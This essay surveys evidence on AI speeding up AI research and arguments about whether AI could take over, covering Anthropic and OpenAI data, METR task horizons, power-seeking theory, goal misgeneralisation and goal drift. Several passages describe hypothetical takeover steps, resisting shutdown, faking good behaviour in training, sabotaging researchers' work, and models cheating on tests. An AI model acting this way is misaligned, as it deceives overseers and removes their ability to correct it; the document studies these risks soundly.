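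Kwa's estimate stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. Kwa argues that if extra code were useless without time to think about what to do with it, researchers would have moved hours out of coding. Total code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for thinking.

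The calculation assumes a line of code was worth as much in 2026 as in 2024, which is doubtful. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable work. If similar wordiness accounts for part of Anthropic's eightfold increase, the increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher to about twofold.

People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic had long put off such work, presumably because it was not worth that much of an engineer's time. The fixes were a real gain, but a smaller one than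 four years of an engineer's best work. After weighing these problems, Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher from coding agents.

### Why staff estimates overstate it too

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people who used the company's most capable internal model put the multiple at about 12, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, because people were answering quick questions on the company's chat system, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

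People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent, when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. They had little practice with the tools, which were much weaker than today's, so there is little reason to expect the same result now. Kwa explains that METR can no longer easily repeat the experiment because too many developers refuse to work without AI.

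Surveys are the obvious substitute, and Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, citing its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a larger survey of its own, METR asked separately about speed and value. Someone might finish a task in a quarter of the time but produce much less than four times the value for their team.

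Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would make AI worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article describes this as very unlikely.

Even a correct figure for individuals would not be the figure for the company, because research also needs computing power. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Applying it to the estimates so far gives these results, with computing power held fixed:

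| Gain per researcher | Where the figure comes from | Gain in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Kwa's estimate from code | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic's poll in March 2026 | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | Informal polls in October 2026 | 3.9 times |

Kwa's estimate leads to about 1.7, and METR's findings imply the same contribution from AI alone. The agreement is encouraging, since one estimate starts from code and the other from benchmarks. But it is partly luck, because Kwa's figure is for the spring, METR's is for October, and the exponent of 0.55 is rough. The October polls imply a pace well above the top of METR's range, which is a good reason to discount them.

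### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic also tests its models directly. Each time it releases one, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

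The 52-fold speedup comes from a test with one goal, fixed in advance, and immediate feedback on each change, so it does not mean that Claude does research 52 times faster. The test resembles the best-case part of research, in which a person has already decided what to try and how to score it. The skill is still valuable because faster code lets the same chips run more experiments. But the gain would be smaller on code that engineers have already tuned, which is closer to the chip's limit.

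A second experiment covered more of the research process. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who worked for about a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the tests and shared results with one another, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing power.

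That is strong evidence that AI can do original experimental work when given a good question. It is weaker evidence about research in general, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI measured its models on its own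 code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it, predict a slowdown, because each further reduction takes several times more of these resources than the one before. Something beyond the usual gains from bigger training runs seems to be causing the acceleration.

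The sevenfold figure is high in large part because the baseline was slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from post-training and reasoning. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, then dropped a long way by GPT-6.2 and further still in an unreleased model. OpenAI may have just returned its attention to pretraining, in which case AI might have contributed little to the change.

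The measurement also has problems. OpenAI held back only a small amount of data for the test, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI has also changed how it splits text into tokens over the years, which can shift the score. The loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the fall, and a drop this large across several models is hard to dismiss. But the record shows only that one part of model development has sped up. It includes no estimate of AI's share of the work, though METR tried to make one for Anthropic.

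### People still direct the work

In interviews, Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by making contributions on its own. McCandlish's summary of METR's finding is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic quotes one employee as saying that people have the ideas, and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

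So the loop runs through the whole company, much as Drexler described. The first premise of the runaway argument, that AI can do the work of improving AI, is already partly true. The doubling at Anthropic is much less informative about the second premise, that each improvement speeds up the next. Good assistants could raise the pace once without raising it further, and a single doubling is consistent with r above or below 1. A better test is whether the next few models bring further rises of similar size.

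People's share of the work is shrinking, though. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research and development. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from the company's internal data that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks to be automated are no harder than the first, which researchers who doubt that AI can pick good ideas would dispute. Doubters have underestimated the pace before. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

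In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The company now says it is "making strong progress" toward the 2028 goal, according to the Indian Express. Such targets are evidence of what a company is trying to build and how much it will spend, but they are weak evidence that it will succeed on time.

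Anthropic argues that progress could keep compounding even if Claude never learns to choose problems well. Most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. If people did only the few per cent of the work that involves setting direction, each of them would steer far more research than before. In the strict version of the task model, the share of work left to people caps the speed-up, but a share of 5 per cent would still allow research to go 20 times as fast.

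At that speed, people would struggle to understand the work they were directing. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it, and a company in a hurry could remove that bottleneck by having Claude do the review instead. Claude already checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they go in. When Anthropic ran the same check on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website.

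## What kind of goals and planning would an AI takeover need?

Claude speeds up Anthropic's research without any aims beyond the tasks that people set. A takeover would need more than this, because an AI system would have to act against people's wishes and keep going while they tried to stop it. Sceptics doubt that engineers can build the goals and planning this requires. Both sides often write about what an AI "wants", but the law professor Peter Salib (2024) explains in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that readers can treat such words as metaphors, because the arguments only require systems to behave as if they had goals.

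### Why a takeover would be hard to engineer

Suppose an AI system set out to make itself impossible to switch off. It would probably need money, computers outside its developers' control, and help from people who didn't know what they were helping with. Gathering these might take months. The system would have to keep the same aim throughout, even though its developers could end its task, clear its memory or replace it. It would have to set new intermediate goals whenever circumstances changed, for instance when a bank froze an account it relied on. It would also have to recover from failures, including ones that alerted its developers, and predict how security staff, police and governments would respond.

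The case for doubt is strongest when we consider these abilities together, because a system that planned brilliantly but misjudged people would probably get caught. An agent that makes a mistake in ordinary work can ask its user for help, but a system can hardly ask the people it is deceiving. Companies also have little reason to build products whose aims outlast the task, because customers pay for agents that do what they ask. But customers also want agents that handle long projects, adapt to changes, recover from errors and understand people. Companies are therefore working hard on most of the abilities a takeover would need, and the doubt applies mainly to lasting goals.

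The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an early version of the sceptical argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes his complaint that worried people confuse real advances in one aspect of AI with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". The requirements above don't include sentience, but they might include volition, in the sense of setting one's own goals.

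The usual examples of misalignment don't involve a will of this kind. A model that tricks its grader has failed at the task people set, but it hasn't adopted a new purpose. A badly specified goal from people might be enough for a takeover if the system could choose its own means.

### Organisms and algorithms

The best arguments that machines can't set their own goals come from the study of living things. In *Agency and Intentionality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) argues that evolution cannot prepare an animal for every situation it might meet, so some animals evolved as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. There are several types of these systems, depending on how the animal regulates itself. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025)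 adds that the species on the line to humans went through a series of distinct, increasingly complex designs, and that humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language.

If AI had to go through a similar sequence, humanlike agency would take several separate breakthroughs, and making present models bigger wouldn't produce them. But Tomasello offers the sequence to AI designers as something to learn from, which suggests that they could reproduce it.

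The philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and argues that no algorithm can have goals of its own. He starts from the cell, whose metabolism makes proteins and fats that take on their working shapes only in the cell's carefully regulated interior. Proteins in the cell's membrane, made by the same metabolism, regulate that interior. Every part depends on the others, so the cell continually makes itself, a property called autopoiesis. An organism therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, to keep itself going, and its other goals grow out of this one. A bacterium swims toward food because doing so keeps it alive.

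People supply a computer program's instructions, data and hardware, so its goals come from outside, however indirectly. A language model's task, for example, is to continue text. Jaeger counts the ability to set and adjust one's own goals as part of general intelligence and concludes that present methods are extremely unlikely to produce it.

A related argument is that algorithms cannot improvise. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have. A coin pays for things, but it can also turn a screw or steady a table. They infer that only organisms, not algorithms, can take up new uses. *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues on similar grounds that no algorithm can fully capture the ability to judge what matters in a situation. Jaeger still held this view in July 2026, according to the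 notes to a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026). Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from mathematics in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that the mind is a complex system, and that no equations describe such systems well enough for a computer to reproduce one.

Even if these arguments are correct about where goals come from, they may not make a takeover any less likely. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and can choose among tasks without direct human intervention. A system could use those abilities to pursue a goal that people gave it in a way that took control from them. Good's homing missile, for example, is dangerous even though an engineer chose its target.

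The argument about improvisation is a more serious problem for the runaway view, since a takeover would involve many situations that nobody had planned for. It works best against a program that looks up its options in a fixed list. Nobody gives a language model such a list, and it can easily suggest turning a screw with a coin. Roli and colleagues could answer that the training data already described that use. But an AI seeking control would rely mostly on uses that people have described at length, such as buying computers with money or getting into accounts with stolen passwords. Claude agents that Anthropic assigned to a safety problem also proposed and tested their own hypotheses, although people had chosen the problem.

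### Goals that serve almost any other goal

A machine has no inborn drive to stay alive, as Jaeger says, but instrumental convergence could still give it a reason to avoid shutdown. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off.

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's as self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added keeping one's options open. Many of these goals are ways of gaining or keeping power.

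In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to make the idea precise. The agent faces a sequence of choices and chance events that ends in a final outcome. A function u scores each outcome between 0 and 1 by how well it meets the agent's final goals. The value of a point in the sequence is the average score the agent can expect if it chooses as well as possible from there on. Tarsney represents ignorance of what the agent wants by drawing u at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

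An agent with no survival instinct might still resist shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a 75 per cent chance that it must stay on to get the outcome it most prefers. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that they defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of goals, and showed that in many environments the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead toward situations of high power.

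Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that this often predicts little about what an agent will do. If one option gives an agent certain access to a few outcomes and another gives it an even chance of access to many, the better option depends on what the agent wants, so nobody could predict its choice without knowing its goals. It is easier to predict that an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most wants. Present systems have never had such a chance, so their behaviour offers limited reassurance.

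The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include who is in charge, an agent that most prefers people to remain in charge can't get what it wants by taking over. The example with four outcomes also treats every goal as equally likely, whereas developers train models on human writing and reward behaviour that people like. How well the result applies to these models depends on how far training moves their goals from a random choice.

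### How much power would an AI seek?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help an agent achieve most goals, and the second is that many agents would actually pursue it. The third, which the takeover argument needs, is that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his personal goals, but he would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because he has other values, such as fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Most people pursue some power, but very few want to rule the world.

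The decision theorist J. Dmitri Gallow makes the related criticism that an agent with random desires would lean toward certain choices but would not be guaranteed to make them. *The Veto Variable* points out that Gallow still finds a lean toward preserving one's desires and toward "choices which afford more choices later on". This lean is much weaker than the certainty that some writers on AI risk suggest, but it would still matter if companies ran millions of agents and people could not easily undo the actions of a few.

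Thorstad also asks how misaligned an AI would have to be to be dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. Known failures are much milder. In one, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head.

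Russell imagines a worse case, in which a superintelligent machine is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this if curing cancer fast were its only aim. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes.

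The exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence about what a system would do because, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system that planned to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them. Models also do things that their makers don't want, as the attempt to tamper with a reward mechanism and the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face show. Understanding what people want evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will do it. But those cases fell far short of an attempt to take control, so they don't refute Thorstad's point about degree.

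Neither side has shown what advanced AI would be like. Tarsney notes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find a lack of support for the claim that AI will seek power, not evidence that it won't. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their own pessimistic argument, still expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human goals. They add that alignment techniques have an uninspiring record so far. If a disaster would be permanent, an unproven argument that it will happen is still a good reason for caution.

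### How much planning is enough?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes two abilities that would make power-seeking likely. A system does "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the Go program, does this, but a thermostat doesn't. Neither does a language model that writes a good business plan on request, because it isn't using the plan to achieve anything. A system has "strategic awareness" if its model of the world covers the effects of gaining power over people. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only a Go board.

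Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on much of what sceptics say a takeover requires. The system's objectives needn't be simple, constant or long-term. It needn't plan all the time or modify itself, and it could consist of many parts that do no planning on their own. The argument also doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion. A power-seeking system is dangerous because it would resist efforts to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination spreads but doesn't resist being cleaned up. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

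This answers part of the sceptical case. Carlsmith's conditions describe a system that would have reason to seek power, but such a system might not get it. If people resisted, a system that planned only a few days ahead would probably fail, unless it could do enough damage in that time or many such systems acted at once. Long-term planning therefore still matters to whether a takeover would succeed.

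Other sceptics accept that AI will be able to plan years ahead but doubt that it would beat people who use AI themselves. They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. Anyone can judge a bridge design or a piece of software soon after it is finished, but it takes years to judge a strategy for a company or a country. A firm consisting entirely of AI would have superb engineers, but so would a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers. The all-AI firm would therefore gain an advantage only if AI were also better at strategy.

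An AI might not be much better than people at long-term planning. In many systems, differences too small to measure grow over time, so beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule. If quick thinking were the key to leadership, most heads of companies and countries would score in the top 0.1 per cent on intelligence tests, and they don't.

Evidence about human leaders is a poor guide to minds far outside the human range. Unpredictability may also favour an agent that gathers money and computers, since these are useful whatever happens. A takeover might not depend on brilliant strategy, because it could consist largely of tasks with quick results, such as breaking into computer networks, where AI's advantage would be greatest. The argument does favour people if the short-term systems on their side do as they ask. An AI adviser with hidden aims would be a serious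 weakness, and a chief executive who could no longer follow its advice would be in charge only in name.

### Goals that nobody designed

Goal-setting could arise in training even if no one knows how to design it, much as natural selection produced goal-directed animals through a process that involves no understanding of goals. Developers reward results rather than writing abilities in directly, so the difficulty of engineering goal-setting doesn't show that AI systems will lack it.

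The 2024 report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* argues that training for difficult research would tend to produce such a trait. Nobody can write down the steps for curing cancer, so people can specify the task only by its result. The work would involve too many unfamiliar obstacles for memorised responses to cover. To succeed, an AI would have to keep working out new strategies that still led to the result.

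This argument is very close to Tomasello's account of why evolution produced agents. Like Roli and colleagues' argument, it starts from the fact that nobody can list every situation in advance. They conclude that algorithms can't cope with this, while the 2024 report concludes that any AI that did cope would pursue outcomes. Both conclusions could be true, because there might never be such an AI. But Roli and colleagues' conclusion becomes weaker as AI systems complete more long, unfamiliar projects.

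The report calls the resulting behaviour consequentialist and defines it by what determines success:

P(success | final state, actions) = P(success | final state)

If an agent's goals concern only outcomes, its success depends on how things turn out, not on what it did along the way. A rule such as "don't kill" makes the actions themselves count. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank follows a rule of this kind. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such rules would hold in a system under strong pressure to get results.

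AI systems might not learn the goals their developers intend. One reason is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal that fits its training equally well. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys, in a setting where keys were scarce. When they gave it more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Salib compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people came to value food and sex for their own sake, partly because planning a day around food is far easier than planning it around the number of one's descendants.

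A bad goal may also be hard to correct. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that penalising power-seeking when people notice it could teach a system to seek power more discreetly. A system with a long-term aim of its own might even behave perfectly in training to keep its developers from changing that aim. This is speculative, and nobody knows how likely training is to produce such a system.

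Thorstad doubts that failures like the one with the keys will carry over to models trained on almost every area of human knowledge, since any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from simple agents, but it is weaker against the 2024 report, which is about the pressure that difficult tasks create and doesn't depend on the system being stupid.

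Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to build AI systems that plan. Planning is useful, training a system to plan may be the easiest way to automate some kinds of work, and planning might emerge as a by-product in any sufficiently sophisticated system. But many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and the risks could deter companies from building systems that plan.

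By this reasoning, training is likely to produce AI that pursues an outcome stubbornly while it has a task, but the goal might not outlast the task. An agent that worked around every obstacle for a week and then stopped would be unlikely to take over. But a goal need only last as long as the takeover does, and companies want agents that can work on a single project for months. The difference between a task and a lasting goal therefore matters less as tasks get longer.

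### Would an AI want to build its successor?

Self-improvement is on Bostrom's list, and the runaway argument usually assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that you can probably achieve more of whatever you want by becoming smarter. Salib argues that the standard case for worrying about AI undermines this assumption. If a more capable system with different goals would endanger people, it would also endanger the less capable AI that built it.

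Salib's example is an AI whose makers reward it for producing paper clips. During training it always makes them by bending metal, so it comes to value bending. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The makers would consider the successor an improvement, but to the original it is a dangerous rival for metal. The original can't simply copy its goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody, itself included, knows how to read. Modifying itself would be no safer, Salib argued in a reply to critics on the AI Alignment Forum (posting as petersalib), because a changed system would want to protect its new goals and would refuse to change back.

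An AI's choice would depend on the order in which it learned to understand this danger, improve AI, and make sure that a successor shared its goals. Salib expects that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can understand the danger, a few can improve AI, and nobody knows how to guarantee a successor's goals. An AI at about human level would therefore see the risk and decline to improve itself, and progress would level off for a time, "at least if the AIs have any say". People would then have a chance to solve alignment first.

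The weakest part of the argument is the idea that self-improvement must put an AI's goals at risk. An AI could get faster chips, run more copies of itself or use better tools without any new training. Salib replies that copies might compete if each valued only its own output, and that a very large increase in speed could change an AI's behaviour. Those risks seem much smaller than the risk of training a new mind, and improvements of this kind might be enough to take a system well past human level.

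Refusing to improve might not be safe for the AI either. If it expected its makers to replace it anyway, it might prefer a successor that shared most of its goals to one that people had designed. Competition could also make refusal risky, because if 99 systems held back and one did not, that one could pull ahead. Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code. But if an AI can't read even its own goals, its code would reveal little about them to others, as Salib partly concedes in a footnote.

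An AI with one crude goal might find it easier to check that a successor shared it than an AI with many subtle ones. If so, Salib's mechanism would slow the systems whose values most resemble ours and leave the others free to build successors. Critics doubt that a simpler goal would help much, because the hard part is reliably giving a system any particular goal.

The evidence since 2024 supports a simpler objection, that people are doing the improving. Salib treats narrow tools that people use to advance AI, and that are unaware of their own situation, as a serious but separate danger. Claude is neither narrow nor obviously unaware. Salib reported that GPT-4 could already explain the risk that one AI poses to another, and much more capable models now help to build their successors whenever staff ask them to. These models may have no lasting goals to protect, in which case Salib's argument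 applies not to them but to the kind of system that sceptics think is hard to build.

If such cautious systems did appear, Salib suggests, they could try to stop people from improving AI as well, by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code or steering them toward dead ends. That might prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, but AI systems would be secretly deciding what people could research, and people would already have lost control of part of their science.

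## How well do today's AI agents choose goals and carry out long plans?

An AI system that tried to take control would have to carry out a long project, keep to its aim throughout, and judge what to pursue along the way. Researchers test these abilities separately, and today's agents do much better on some than on others. They often finish long tasks when someone gives them a clear goal and a way to check the result. They are less reliable on messy everyday work, and weaker still at judging what is worth doing.

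### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measure of long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written like this:

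P = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log₂ t − a))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. METR estimates a and b separately for each model. A higher a means a more capable model, and a higher b means success falls faster as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50 per cent, which is where b·log₂ t equals a.

METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success, which are much shorter. It put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80 per cent horizon as about 4 hours. Both figures come from the same curve, which is defined by two numbers, so they are not independent measurements. According to a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, better results on very long tasks can lower the 80 per cent figure.

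A 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person. People often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours, but agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks that take people about the same time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

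The measure partly reflects planning ability, because METR counts a task as long only if the work can't easily be split into shorter tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task. A typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

### The results for November 2026

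When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had horizons of about an hour, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. A year later, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models precisely. The range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

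It then added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. At that rate the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. That begins to approach the months of preparation a takeover might need.

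On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. People differ widely in speed, and a systematic error as large as that difference would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon would be about 12 or 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

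An error that changes every task's estimated length by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, which is why the doubling time is so robust. The slope would change if that factor grew with task length. ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

Even a reliable past trend is weak evidence of how long it will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to METR's results, and they match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. Someone who projects horizons of months or years therefore relies mainly on a view about what drives progress, such as the feedback loop in AI research.

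Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. A model cheats, in METR's sense, when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as its designers expected. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent harness. Counting these runs as failures shortens the horizon, although working out how to beat a test may itself take considerable skill.

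### Horizons on real work

The most common objection to the time horizon is that its tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and says METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR itself lists several ways its tasks differ from real work. They have answers that a computer can score, so they leave little room for value judgements. They involve no other agents, seldom require economising on scarce resources, and rarely penalise a single mistake. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low standard and writing software is only one kind of work.

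These differences matter a great deal for a takeover, where an agent would face opponents and limited resources, and a single mistake might alert everyone. An agent that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 11 per cent of the time. This calculation underestimates its chances in ordinary software work, where it can notice an error and try again, but it fits much better when the first failure alerts security staff.

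Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate how well their agents perform when the companies use them. The estimate is that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague instructions and faulty tools. Projecting general test scores onto METR's scale gives tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

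OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The other two rows are a rough calculation that applies the kind of curve METR uses to those rates, treating the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
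| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks. The 80 per cent horizon barely moved, which agrees with Naam's finding that it grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Agents became far more likely to complete hard tasks but only slightly more reliable on easy ones. However, two points in time are weak evidence of a trend, and researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them.

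METR's choice of people to time can explain much of the remaining gap. It times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project might finish in as little as a tenth of the time. This could account for most of the gap at 50 per cent success, where the 27-hour horizon is about 12 times the one in the table. It cannot account for the 33-fold gap at 80 per cent. Naam is right that METR's figures do not describe an agent's working day, but the data also show rapid growth on real work.

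The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs models for users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that an agent reports as finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

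### Do agents keep to the goal they were given?

An agent can fail at a long project because a step is too hard or because it gradually stops pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models trade shares in a simulated market. They gave each model a goal at the start, then exposed it to pressure toward a competing one. Every model drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the record of past actions got longer, models became more likely to repeat earlier patterns of behaviour, and this tendency correlated with drift. The drift therefore seems to have come from habit rather than from a decision to pursue a new goal.

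*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, most of which resisted the pressure. But many drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. If a project is too long for one agent to complete in a single run, and each agent works from the notes of the one before, a small deviation could pass from agent to agent. A secret aim that required many agents to cooperate could drift in the same way.

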